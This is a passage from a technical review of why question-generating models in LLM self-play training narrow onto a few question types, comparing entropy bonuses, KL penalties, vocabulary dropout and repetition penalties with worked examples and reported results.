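In self-play the solver trains on the questions, so the best-paying type doesn't stay the best. Suppose that a round of training on one type lowers that type's reward by 0.2, because the solver's answers now mostly agree. Suppose also that the solver gets rusty at whatever it doesn't practise, so each other type regains 0.04 a round until it is back at its starting value. In every round the questioner moves entirely to the best-paying type, and breaks ties in the order of the columns. The rewards at the start of each round are then:

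| Round | Dates | Names | Numbers | Places | Causes | The questioner asks about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | dates |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | names |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | numbers |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | places |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.40 | dates |

This is mode cycling. The questioner is completely collapsed in every round, although its questions across all five rounds cover four types. It returns to dates before asking any questions about causes. Forgetting speeds up this return. Without forgetting, the questioner would ask about causes in round 5 but still return to dates in round 6, because dates would then have the highest remaining reward, at 0.30.

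A stable mixture is also possible. If the questioner asked about dates just often enough to keep the reward for date questions at 0.4, all five types would give the same reward, and no change in the mix would increase it. The questioner in the table overshoots this balance because it switches entirely to the type with the highest reward while the solver stays fixed. Short phases, like R-Zero's, should reduce the overshoot.

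The reward for a given set of questions may fall slowly as the solver trains. Li, He and colleagues trained a questioner to avoid repetition, took 200 of its questions from the first round, had GPT-4o supply the answers, and tested the solver on them at each later stage. The untrained solver got 47.5% right, rising to 55.0% after one round of training and 60.5% after five. If accuracy were the same as agreement, which it isn't, the uncertainty reward for these questions would have fallen only from 0.475 to 0.395 over the five rounds. A solver that sees a narrow set of questions would probably learn them faster, since each one is practice for the others.

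Dineen and colleagues found a much sharper change when they ran R-Zero themselves. Almost all the loss of variety happened between the first and second rounds. Over those rounds, what they call mean difficulty rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with a four-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with an eight-billion-parameter one. This measure is apparently the average share of the solver's answers that agree, so the increase means the questions had become easier. They had become too easy, because in this version a question earns nothing when agreement exceeds 0.7. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the larger questioner's questions fell in the range required for the solver's training data.

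This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the linear argument. A questioner that had maximised its reward would be writing questions that split the solver's answers evenly, but this one had narrowed to a type that was no longer rewarded, so most of its questions received nothing.

The toy case suggests one explanation. Suppose date questions make up 99% of the output when their reward drops to 0.3. Every other type now earns a reward 0.1 higher, the same gap as before in the opposite direction. By Sinha and colleagues' equation, the shares start to move back about sixteen times more slowly than they moved from an even mix, because the questioner rarely writes the questions that would now succeed. If GRPO compares questions in groups of four, only about one group in 25 would contain a question that isn't about dates. The other 24 would compare date questions only with one another,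 which provides no information about the alternatives. A questioner with only a few update steps per round could easily keep writing mostly date questions.

A changing solver can lead the questioner to cycle between question types, settle into a stable mixture or get stuck on one type, depending on how fast each side learns and how far the questioner has already narrowed. A questioner that tests summaries would face even less pressure to change. The summary writer can learn which facts the questions ask about, but if the source contains 60 dates and figures and the summary has room for 6, it would still fail most questions about dates.

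### The comparison with generative adversarial networks

Researchers often call this narrowing mode collapse, a term from generative adversarial networks. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced these networks in 2014, mainly to generate images. One network, the generator, turns random noise into an image. Another, the discriminator, learns to tell real images from generated ones by estimating the probability that each image is real. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator rates as likely to be real. A mode is a cluster of similar examples in the data, such as pictures of the digit 7. In mode collapse, the generator produces examples from only one or a few of these clusters.

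Mathematically, a single generator update closely resembles the toy case. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that the best generator against a fixed discriminator produces only the image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The generator's score is an average over the images it produces, so it is highest when they are all the top-scoring image. They describe each ordinary generator update as a partial collapse towards producing that one image.

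The discriminator then reacts. If data and generated images occur at x with probabilities p_data(x) and p_G(x), the best discriminator gives

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)).

Suppose the data fall into eight equally common clusters and the generator produces only one of them. In that cluster D is 0.125 / (0.125 + 1), or about 0.11, and in the seven neglected clusters it is 1. The generator would therefore get a much higher reward in any other cluster. If it moves to one, the discriminator adapts, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Metz and colleagues observed this with eight clusters of points arranged in a circle, where the generator moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time. Their experiment shows mode cycling much more clearly than anything published about question generators.

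Two early remedies for this pattern were minibatch discrimination and unrolling. Minibatch discrimination, from 2016, lets the discriminator examine a batch of images together, so it can detect when they are too alike. A penalty on similar questions within a batch works in a comparable way. Metz and colleagues proposed unrolling. Before each generator update, the system computes how the discriminator would change over the next several steps, then adjusts the generator to do well against that future version. This discourages collapse onto one image, because the future discriminator would have learned to reject it.

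Unrolling helped but did not solve the problem. On images of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations, an ordinary generator with a small discriminator covered about 31 of them. With ten steps of unrolling, it covered about 327. With a discriminator twice as large, the figures were 628 without unrolling and 817 with it. Applying the idea to a questioner would mean predicting how a language model will change after training on a given set of questions, which takes far more computation. The prediction would also be harder to use, because the method relies on gradients passing from the discriminator back into the generator, and gradients cannot pass through a written question.

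The analogy with generative adversarial networks is weakest on what counts as success. Against the best possible discriminator, a network's generator does best when its distribution, p_G, matches the data distribution, p_data, and the discriminator's output, D, is then one half everywhere. A collapsed generator has missed this optimum of the game, even if each step towards collapse improved its score. A better discriminator, or a generator that looks further ahead, should therefore help.

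A questioner rewarded only for difficulty has no comparable target to match. In the toy case with a fixed solver, the questioner maximises its reward by writing only date questions, and a more effective training method would reach that result sooner. A solver that learns pushes the questioner away from the question types the solver has just practised, but not towards any particular mix. If some type stays hard however much the solver trains, because the questions are ambiguous or the summary has no room for the answers, permanent collapse onto that type can maximise the questioner's reward even when the solver learns.

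Sinha and colleagues also compare collapse under reinforcement learning with collapse in these networks, but they trace the cause to the objective, which suggests that the resemblance is mainly in the symptoms. The behaviour of two models that take turns reacting to each other carries over, but the guarantee that variety is the right answer doesn't, because it came from the data.

Designers can set their own target for the mix of questions, but the obvious one, matching the report's contents as a generator matches its data, may be a poor choice. In the invented report, 60 of the 65 facts are dates and figures, so a questioner that matched it perfectly would ask about them 92% of the time.

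## The case for keeping the questioner random: entropy bonuses and masking

Supporters of this remedy blame narrowing on a loss of entropy. They argue that as training makes the questioner more predictable, it stops generating unusual questions that might earn a higher reward. They therefore propose keeping its output random throughout training.

Much of the evidence comes from solvers. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a solver's entropy drops sharply early in training unless designers intervene, and that its performance then levels off. They fitted the relation

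R = −a·e^H + b,

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. As H falls towards zero, R rises towards b − a and can go no higher. Cui and colleagues therefore describe entropy as something the model spends to improve, and argue that training stalls when it runs out.

Dineen and colleagues apply the same argument to questioners. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) offer some direct evidence in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*. They studied the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which a single model both writes and solves programming tasks. The model's entropy fell during training, but stayed higher when they stopped updating the model on its question-writing. They suggest that self-play may need explicit entropy regularisation or another way to encourage varied questions. But they measured entropy token by token, which doesn't show how many types of task the model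 was writing.

### Adding a bonus for entropy

The most direct method adds t times the questioner's entropy to the reward that training maximises. For the toy case with five question types, where dates earn 0.5 and the others 0.4, the objective becomes

J = Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ − t Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The second term makes the objective curved instead of linear. Moving a little probability to a rare type now adds more entropy than moving it to a common one. At the maximum, no small move between two types can improve J, so rᵢ − t log pᵢ must be the same for every type. Rearranging gives

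pᵢ ∝ exp(rᵢ / t).

The result depends heavily on t:

| Weight t | Share of dates | Share of each other type | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 19% | 0.423 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 15% | 0.440 |
| 0.05 | 65% | 9% | 0.465 |
| 0.01 | 99.98% | 0.005% | 0.500 |

With t at 0.5, the reward has almost no effect on which questions the questioner generates, and at 0.01 the bonus has almost none. The useful range also depends on the gap between rewards. In the earlier example of a one-page summary, questions about dates and figures earned 0.9 and questions about causes earned 0.2. With t at 0.1, that gap of 0.7 makes questions about dates and figures about 1,100 times as common as questions about causes, compared with 2.7 times for the toy case's gap of 0.1. In self-play the gaps change as the solver learns, so a weight that works in one round may fail in the next.

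Designers can adjust the weight of the entropy bonus during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests adjusting it to keep the model's entropy from falling below its level before reinforcement learning. *CDE* (2025) uses a related bonus that is larger for sentences to which the model assigned low probability. It caps this bonus relative to the ordinary reward so that the model doesn't sacrifice quality for novelty.

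Sinha and colleagues instead change the reward itself, dividing each outcome's reward by the probability that the model produces it, so a common outcome earns less each time. The mix stops changing when every type earns the same after this division, which happens when the shares are proportional to the original rewards. In the toy case, dates would get 24% and each other type 19%, with no weight to tune. For a questioner, though, the designer would need the probability of a question's type, and a language model readily supplies only the probability of the question's exact wording.

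### Staying close to the starting model

Many systems already use a relative of the entropy bonus, the KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows that it equals an entropy bonus plus a term that favours outputs the reference model finds probable. If the reference model asks about type i with share qᵢ and the penalty has weight β, the best shares are

pᵢ ∝ qᵢ exp(rᵢ / β).

Suppose the reference model's questions are 30% dates, 30% names, 25% numbers, 14% places and 1% causes. With the toy rewards and β at 0.1, dates rise to 54% and causes fall to 0.7%. If cause questions earned 0.5, the same as date questions, their share would rise only to 1.8%, and there would still be 30 date questions for every cause question. Lowering β to 0.01 would nearly eliminate the other three types but leave this ratio unchanged.

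GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under the usual KL penalty, collapse is often the correct solution to the problem the designers set. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and at a typical penalty weight such as 0.001, one output gets almost all the probability. They note that an entropy bonus has this problem too. When rewards are equal, the KL penalty preserves the reference model's relative probabilities, so a good output that was rare stays rare. *SAGE* (2026) makes the same criticism of the penalty for solutions to reasoning problems.

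GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good outputs that the reference model rarely produces. In the example above with β at 0.1, cause questions would need 0.34 more reward than date questions to become equally common. The uncertainty reward cannot provide this difference because date questions already earn its maximum of 0.5, so the remedy would add it artificially. They report more varied outputs without a loss of quality from language models and from a model that designs molecules, but none of these models was a questioner trained against a solver.

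If the reference model is the previous version of the questioner, as in R-Zero's printed formula, the factor exp(rᵢ/β) applies again each time the reference changes. Assuming that rewards stay fixed and training reaches the optimum each time, an even mix with β at 0.1 would become 40% date questions after the first change and 97% after the fifth.

Questioners can narrow even under a KL penalty. Dineen and colleagues' R-Zero runs narrowed early despite a KL weight of 0.01 and the usual repetition penalty. By the formula, a reward advantage of 0.1 at that weight can multiply the ratio between two question types by about 22,000. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used weights of 0.1 and 0.05 to train models to write mathematics and programming tasks. The reward came from a small classifier that predicted whether a solver would find a task suitably hard, and models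 optimised against a single classifier collapsed onto one topic. These weights aren't directly comparable with the 0.01 in the R-Zero runs, because the classifier's raw score is on a different scale from the uncertainty reward.

A heavier penalty preserves more variety but makes the reward less effective. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) varied the penalty's weight for a questioner that tried to draw toxic text from another model. Higher weights made its questions more varied but less successful, and no weight achieved both variety and success. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a solver. A weight of 0.04 delayed collapse but substantially lowered accuracy.

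### Removing tokens at random

A simpler way to increase randomness is to raise the sampling temperature. To choose each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then samples token v with probability proportional to exp(ℓᵥ/T), where ℓᵥ is its logit and T is the temperature. Raising T makes the probabilities more equal.

Raising the temperature also makes mistakes more likely at every token. If each of 100 tokens has a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, about 90% of questions contain no mistakes. At 98% per token, only 13% do. When Dineen and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5 or above, the questioner wrote too few valid question-and-answer pairs to fill a batch, and the run failed in the first round. Smaller increases may not stop the loss of entropy either. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites earlier work in which a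 higher temperature delayed that loss during training but did not prevent it.

Dineen and colleagues propose vocabulary dropout instead. Before each batch, the system draws a new random mask that removes each token from the questioner's vocabulary with a probability of 15% in one version and 25% in another. The mask sets the logits of removed tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. A small group of tokens is exempt, including the tags around the question and the notation for the final answer, because the system can't read a question without them.

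The mask applies both while the questioner trains and while it writes questions for the solver. It affects only sampling, and the training update still computes probabilities over the full vocabulary, so the model can keep learning about tokens missing from a particular batch.

A mask of this kind differs from an entropy bonus in two ways. First, the questioner cannot write a masked token, such as "smallest", however high the reward. A predictable questioner loses some of its entropy bonus, but a high enough reward can outweigh that loss, as the toy case with t at 0.01 shows. Second, the mask changes with every batch, so the questioner can't rely on any one substitute. If "smallest" were masked permanently, the questioner could learn to write "least" instead and settle into a new template.

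The mask is especially likely to disrupt long fixed phrases. If a template depends on ten different unprotected tokens, all ten are available in only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of batches under the stronger mask, and in about 20% under the weaker one. The mask also preserves the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens, whereas a high temperature makes nonsense more likely relative to sensible words. The questioner has to use a worse token only where the mask has removed the best one.

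### How the masked questions changed

In the R-Zero runs by Dineen and colleagues, the 25% mask roughly halved the overlap in wording between questions. By the fifth round, the questions used 36% more distinct tokens with the 4-billion-parameter model and 52% more with the 8-billion-parameter model, even though the masked questioners produced fewer questions.

They also reported the Vendi score, which uses embeddings to estimate how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. The table gives the scores for runs with the 25% mask, including those that used it in only one of the two phases.

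| Model | When the mask applied | Round 1 | Rounds 1–5 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | never | 44.6 | 52.1 |
| 4 billion | training only | 46.1 | 55.7 |
| 4 billion | writing only | 59.7 | 64.3 |
| 4 billion | both | 61.5 | 70.2 |
| 8 billion | never | 40.0 | 42.2 |
| 8 billion | training only | 41.9 | 46.1 |
| 8 billion | writing only | 52.9 | 55.5 |
| 8 billion | both | 51.1 | 57.2 |

The full method raised the pooled score by about 35% for both models. Most of this gain appeared in the first round, and most of it came from masking the questioner while it wrote. Masking it only during training added less than four points to either pooled score. A large part of the effect therefore seems to come from disturbing the output of a questioner that has already narrowed, which weakens the theory that the method works mainly by stopping reinforcement learning from reducing entropy. The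 source of the effect may not matter for the solver, since it trains on the questions as written.

Masking still helped training. With the larger model, pooling all five rounds raised the score over the first round by only 2.2 points without a mask, but by 6.1 points with the full method, so the masked questioner kept producing new material for longer. In a separate test without any questioner, Dineen and colleagues trained one model on grade-school mathematics. Its entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10 without a mask, and a light 5% mask left the final entropy 3.8 times as high.

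The masked questioners made more errors. By the fifth round, their answers to their own questions were right about 32% of the time, compared with 38% without a mask, possibly because the mask sometimes removes a token that the correct answer needs. To check whether the extra variety was just extra errors, Dineen and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini pick out the well-posed questions among those of suitable difficulty. On these, the mask still raised the Vendi score by 11.4 points with the smaller model and 7.5 with the larger one.

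Among questions whose stated answer was also correct, the gains in variety fell to 7.1 and 2.8 points. The figure for the larger model may be too high, because the masked questioner produced 325 correct questions and the ordinary one only 163, and a larger set has more room for variety. The comparison is cleaner for the smaller model, where the counts were 269 and 275. Some of the added variety was noise, but a good part of it remained when only questions with correct answers were counted.

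The mask also made more of the questions usable. With the larger model, it raised the share of suitable difficulty from 6.4% to 17.6%.

### Restraining a few tokens

Dineen and colleagues compared their mask with KL-Cov and Clip-Cov, two methods by Cui and colleagues. Both methods are based on an explanation of why entropy falls. Reinforcing a token that was already probable reduces entropy, while reinforcing a rare one increases it. The overall change therefore depends on the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage, which is how much better the output scored than the others in its group. Cui and colleagues found that this covariance is positive through most of training, so entropy keeps falling.

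Both methods act only on tokens with high covariance. With the settings that Dineen and colleagues used, KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the 0.2% of tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov excludes 0.02% of tokens from the update, chosen at random from those whose covariance lies in a high range.

These methods can keep a solver's entropy up. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running them in the verl training software, reports that after entropy levelled off in ordinary training, it stayed more than ten times higher with KL-Cov. *What Broke & Why* (2026) used the same Clip-Cov settings as Dineen and colleagues on a model trained for multi-step tasks, and the model's entropy fell slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64.

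Methods that preserve entropy can also fail badly. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter solver trained with Clip-Cov dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% on a mathematics test within 400 steps, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. Once nearly every answer failed, the solver had no differences in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov had few tokens to act on. Another method in the same comparison drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet a solver of the same size trained with it scored 71.0%. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* therefore treats total entropy as an ambiguous sign of a model's health and advises against simply maximising it.

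KL-Cov and Clip-Cov barely changed the questions that R-Zero's questioner generated. Dineen and colleagues compared the fifth-round questions on four measures, including length and the number of distinct numerical values. Both methods stayed within 2% of ordinary training on every measure, while vocabulary dropout changed all four substantially. It is unclear from this comparison whether KL-Cov and Clip-Cov failed to preserve the questioner's entropy or preserved it without affecting the questions.

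### Different words, same type

The main objection to this approach is that a questioner can have high entropy while always asking the same type of question. Suppose one questioner writes only "In what year did X happen?" and picks X evenly from 1,000 events. Its entropy is about 10 bits. Another picks evenly from 50 fixed questions, ten from each of five types, so its entropy is about 5.6 bits. By this measure, the questioner that asks only about years is much more random.

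The entropy of the questions has two parts,

H(question) = H(type) + H(question given type),

and the bonus pays equally for both. A questioner can therefore collect it by changing the event, the constants in a polynomial or the wording, without ever asking a different type of question.

The toy calculation hides this problem because it treats each type as a single option. If type i contains Nᵢ distinct questions that all earn rᵢ, an entropy bonus over individual questions gives the type a total share proportional to

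Nᵢ exp(rᵢ / t).

An entropy bonus gives question types with more variants a larger share of the questions. The report in the earlier example has 60 dates and figures and 5 causal claims. If each had one question and all questions earned the same reward, 92% of the questions would be about dates and figures, whatever the size of the bonus. If the questions about dates and figures earned 0.5 and the causal ones 0.4, that share would be 97% with t at 0.1. A mathematical template whose constants can take any value has an almost unlimited number of variants, so an entropy bonus could favour it.

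Hong and colleagues provide some experimental support. They gave their questioner, a small GPT-2 model, an entropy bonus and two novelty rewards. One novelty reward was higher when a question shared fewer word sequences with the questioner's earlier questions, and the other when its embedding was less similar to theirs. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety as measured by embeddings but did not affect overlap in wording. The novelty rewards increased variety more clearly, and all three together increased it most. Hong and colleagues explain that a random questioner can keep drawing from the same few successful questions, because an entropy bonus does not depend on what the questioner has already written. They measured variety in wording and embeddings but did not count question types.

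Supporters of entropy control are right that a questioner needs some randomness to vary its question types, because the entropy of the types can never exceed the entropy of the questions. But choosing evenly among five types takes only 2.3 bits, and an average of just 0.1 bits per token adds up to 6 bits over a 60-token question. A questioner whose entropy looks very low may still have more than enough to vary its question types, if anything in its training encouraged it to.

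Vocabulary dropout also does not target question types, since the mask removes tokens regardless of their meaning. Its higher Vendi scores suggest that the questions changed in content as well as wording, but the embeddings behind those scores can also reflect a new setting or a longer story. In one printed pair, the question generated without masking is how many batches Sarah needs to bake 60 cookies on five trays that hold 12 each. In the question generated with masking, she bakes 120 items for a school sale, half of them sugar cookies and four fifths of the rest oat cakes, and the solver must find how many granola bars are left. The second question takes more steps, but both are short arithmetic stories about baking. Dineen and colleagues did not sort the questions by task, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from new types of question and how much from more elaborate versions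 of the old ones.

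## The case for penalising repetition

Entropy bonuses and masks make a questioner's output more random, but they don't distinguish a new type of question from a new wording. Supporters of repetition penalties point out that the uncertainty reward scores each question on its own. If a question about dividing polynomials splits the solver's answers evenly, it scores 0.5, and so does the hundredth such question in the same batch. The score doesn't fall as the batch becomes more repetitive, so the designer has to penalise repetition directly.

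On this view, a rising reward is no evidence that the questions are varied. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) tracked a self-play system for nine rounds. The questioner's and solver's rewards gradually rose, but the epiplexity of the tasks, an estimate of how much learnable structure they contain, was unstable. Epiplexity doesn't count question types, so this result supports the general point about rewards more than the claim about narrowing.

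### Charging for shared wording

R-Zero has had a repetition penalty from the start. Huang and colleagues compute the BLEU score of every pair of questions in a batch. The score runs from 0 for texts that share no wording to 1 for identical texts. An algorithm then puts questions in the same cluster if their distance, 1 − BLEU, is below 0.5. If a question's cluster holds |C| of the B questions in the batch, its reward becomes

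max(0, u − λ|C| / B),

where u is the uncertainty reward and λ is a weight, which Huang and colleagues set to 1. A question in a cluster that holds 30% of the batch therefore loses 0.3.

In the toy case with five question types, date questions earn 0.5 and the others 0.4. Suppose the algorithm sorts questions by type perfectly, so each question loses an amount equal to its type's share. Training makes a type more common while its questions earn more than average after the deduction, so the mix settles where reward minus share is equal for all types. This happens at 28% dates and 18% for each other type, since 0.5 − 0.28 and 0.4 − 0.18 are both 0.22. Without the penalty, every question would end up being a date question. Unlike an entropy bonus, the penalty doesn't favour types with many variants, as long as the algorithm puts all the variants of a type in one cluster.

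The result depends on the scale of the reward. The toy rewards use the version of the uncertainty reward with a maximum value of 0.5. Huang and colleagues give a version twice as large, with the same penalty weight. On that scale, the mix settles at 36% dates and 16% for each of the other types.

This kind of penalty is better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one. If all four questions in a GRPO group belong to the same cluster, they lose the same amount, and the deduction cancels when the system subtracts the group's mean. Once nearly all questions are about dates, this happens in most groups.

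### How rewording avoids the penalty

The calculation above assumed that all date questions fall into one cluster. If their wording varies enough for the algorithm to split them into m equal clusters, each date question loses only 1/m as much. The mix then settles further towards dates:

| Clusters of date questions | Share of dates | Share of each other type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 18% |
| 2 | 47% | 13% |
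| 5 | 78% | 6% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

With ten clusters, a questioner that writes only date questions earns 0.5 − 1/10 = 0.4 for each, as much as it would earn for any other type, so the penalty no longer gives it an incentive to vary. On Huang and colleagues' published scale, five clusters are enough to remove that incentive.

Date questions with unusual wording fall into small clusters and receive a smaller penalty, so training makes unusual wording more common even if the questioner doesn't plan it.

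Real question types can split even further. In the audit by Li, Huang and colleagues, R-Zero divided one type into 22 clusters. That type contained at least 40 of the 200 sampled questions. If 40 questions were all in one cluster, each would lose 0.2, compared with about 0.01 if they were spread evenly over 22 clusters.

BLEU catches the most obvious repetition. Two of the questions about n, n + 1 and n + 2 that Li, He and colleagues quote differ only in their three divisors. The BLEU score between them is above 0.7 by the standard formula, so R-Zero would put them in the same cluster. A generator therefore can't avoid the penalty just by changing the constants in a long template.

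Two questions can have a low BLEU score just because their stories differ. The two questions about painting a row of houses score well below 0.5, because one describes a small town where each house is red, blue or green, and the other describes a mayor who assigns colours from a palette.

Li, He and colleagues also give three versions of the question about the letters of MATHEMATICS as an example of wording that misleads BLEU, but this example is less convincing. With punctuation ignored, the versions score between about 0.54 and 0.69 against one another, which is close enough to share a cluster. They also came from different rounds, and R-Zero compares questions only within a batch, so the penalty would have missed them whatever their BLEU scores.

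Li, He and colleagues found that the repetition penalty fell steadily over R-Zero's training while repetition rose, both within rounds and between them. This pattern is consistent with the generator evading the penalty, but the fall may also have another cause. In the examples they print, R-Zero's questions gain more conditions in later rounds, and longer questions with more conditions may share fewer word sequences even if nothing rewards the difference. In either case, the penalty had stopped tracking the repetition it was supposed to discourage.

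### Remembering earlier questions

R-Zero discards each batch after scoring it, so the questioner can return to an old type without penalty. In the earlier example of mode cycling, it returned to date questions in round 5 because their reward was 0.42, compared with 0.40 for questions about causes, which it had never generated. Deducting just over 0.02 from the date questions for resembling those of round 1 would have led it to generate questions about causes instead.

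One way to add such a deduction is to keep the old questions and compare new ones with them. *OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to write and solve mathematics problems, starting from "What is 1+1?". Every valid problem goes into a pool. Part of the reward for a new problem is its cosine distance from the nearest problem in the pool, measured on embeddings of the problems' text. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, and the constant cancels when training subtracts the group's mean reward, so this term works as a penalty on similarity to the nearest earlier problem.

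The distance reward can outweigh a poor score for difficulty. For example, one calculus problem from step 156 of training had a solve rate of 0.375, meaning 37.5% of the sampled answers agreed. OpenSIR gives no difficulty reward to problems with a solve rate below 0.5. According to Kwan and colleagues, such problems still score well overall because they are far from earlier ones and have long solutions.

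With the distance reward, the model's problems covered 5,914 distinct concepts, compared with 3,328 without it. Annotators also sorted small samples of problems by topic and found that, by step 200, OpenSIR's problems had spread from algebra, arithmetic and geometry to calculus, optimisation, trigonometry and statistics, while R-Zero's were concentrated in a few topics. This is good evidence that the reward broadens the questions, but the number of concepts is a poor measure of how evenly the questions are spread across them, because a model could cover thousands of concepts once each while most of its questions repeat one exercise.

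The broadening also didn't last. When Kwan and colleagues extended one run from 200 to 500 steps, the problems had narrowed again in topic and difficulty by step 300. They don't establish why, but one possible reason is that as the pool grows, almost every new problem has a near neighbour in it, so the distance rewards become too similar to steer the model. They acknowledge trying only one embedding model.

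Li, He and colleagues keep a memory too, but compare each question with the whole memory as well as with its nearest neighbour. Their system, R-Diverse, adds two changes to R-Zero: this memory and a different measure of similarity. If φ(q) is the embedding of question q, and M is the set of stored embeddings, then

P_max(q) = max cos(φ(q), e) over all e in M,

P_mean(q) = (1/|M|) Σ cos(φ(q), e) over all e in M.

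P_max is the similarity to the closest earlier question, and P_mean is the average similarity to all of them. The memory penalty is

P(q) = ½[P_max(q) − 0.5]₊ + ½[P_mean(q) − 0.25]₊,

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The maximum discourages copies of individual questions. The mean discourages questions that copy no single predecessor but still fall in a crowded region.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on how crowded that region is. An exact copy of an isolated question, with an average similarity of 0.25 or less to the memory, loses 0.25. That leaves half of the highest possible uncertainty reward, so an isolated repeat can still yield a positive reward. If the average similarity is 0.8, a copy loses 0.525, which is more than any question can earn.

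The memory misses some repetition because it stores only questions that passed the filter on solver agreement. If the questioner repeatedly writes a type that is too easy or too hard for the solver, the memory does not include those questions.

Li, He and colleagues also use the memory to train the solver, drawing 30% of its training questions from earlier rounds. This should further reduce the incentive for mode cycling, because a solver that keeps practising old question types forgets them more slowly, so it takes longer before the generator can benefit from returning to them.

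### Comparing solutions

A memory is only useful if it recognises repeats. R-Diverse therefore compares the programs that solve the questions, as in the audit of R-Zero. The coding model that writes these programs has to keep each question's numbers in a separate list of inputs. For example, a question about a farm with chickens and rabbits that have 35 heads and 94 legs becomes the task of solving

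x + y = n₁ and 2x + 4y = n₂.

A question about motorcycles and cars with a given number of vehicles and wheels leads to the same equations. Another model converts the program into an embedding, which R-Diverse uses for both the memory penalty and the penalty within a batch.

Huang and colleagues chose BLEU because it was fast, but comparing programs was slightly faster, since BLEU has to process every pair of questions. A round of R-Diverse took about six hours, compared with seven and a half for R-Zero, although some of the difference came from better scheduling.

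With both changes, the share of questions that GPT-4o judged to repeat an earlier round fell from 59% to 53% during training, but it rose under R-Zero. Both changes also seem to help the solver, which scored about three points lower without the memory and two points lower without the program comparison.

The fall in repeats is encouraging, but the test is not fully independent of the training. GPT-4o compared each question only with the three earlier questions whose programs were most similar, and the questioner had been trained to make its programs dissimilar. GPT-4o might therefore have missed a repeated question that had a program unlike the original's. More than half of the questions still counted as duplicates, although GPT-4o's broad definition of a duplicate inflates that figure.

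The questioner still found questions of suitable difficulty despite the penalties. In each of the five rounds, the solver it trained against answered between 47% and 50.5% of a sample of its questions correctly, using GPT-4o's answers as the key. The questioner's entropy per token also rose from 0.64 to 0.94, while R-Zero's stayed low. R-Diverse has no entropy bonus, so a penalty on repetition can apparently restore randomness as a side effect.

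Li, He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not work for tasks that are hard to express as code. This is a serious limitation for a questioner that tests summaries. A program for "In what year did the factory close?" would just return a fixed value, as would programs for questions about names, places and causes, so the programs could look alike even when the questions differ. If every question then received the same penalty, the mix of question types would not change.

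### Measuring what is new to the solver

*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, detects repetition from the solver's internal vectors, without using code. A language model computes these vectors to represent the text at each stage as it processes a question. OCNR trains a detector to use them to recognise problems that the solver has already trained on. The questioner receives a smaller reward for problems that the detector recognises. Lee and colleagues argue that variety alone is not enough, because a set of questions can look varied and still contain little that is new to the solver.

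Li, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the method from its published description to compare it with their own. They represented each question by the average of the vectors in the solver's last layer. The detector used distance from a single learned centre in that space to separate questions the solver had trained on from questions they had held back. The novelty score counted towards the questioner's reward with a weight of 0.3. The method required 20,000 candidate questions per round instead of 10,000.

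This approach improves on comparing programs because it can handle any question the solver can read, and its measure changes as the solver learns. But a single centre is a crude record of what the solver has seen. If the solver has trained on dates and names, and these lie far apart, the centre could fall between them. A familiar date question might then look newer than an unfamiliar question near the centre. The vectors probably reflect a question's subject and wording as well as its task. If so, a date question about an unfamiliar event could earn a novelty reward for the event alone.

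### Asking a model to compare two questions

The methods above turn each question into a point and measure the distances between points. Li, Huang and colleagues take a simpler approach in their system, R-Quest, and ask a language model whether two questions are variations of the same exercise. The model is a copy of the untrained base model with its weights fixed. Its instructions define a repeat much as the team's audit of R-Zero did, and it must answer "different" unless the questions share a clear and specific pattern.

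A batch starts with 2,048 questions, so comparing every pair would take about two million judgments. R-Quest instead compares each question with K = 8 randomly chosen others from the batch, which takes about 16,000 judgments. If the model finds any match, the question loses its entire uncertainty reward.

Suppose that m of the other B − 1 questions in the batch are of the same type. The chance that none of them is among the K chosen for comparison is

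C(B − 1 − m, K) / C(B − 1, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. For a large batch this is close to (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the share of the other questions that are of the same type:

| Share of the same type | Chance of keeping the reward, K = 8 | Chance of keeping the reward, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.3% |

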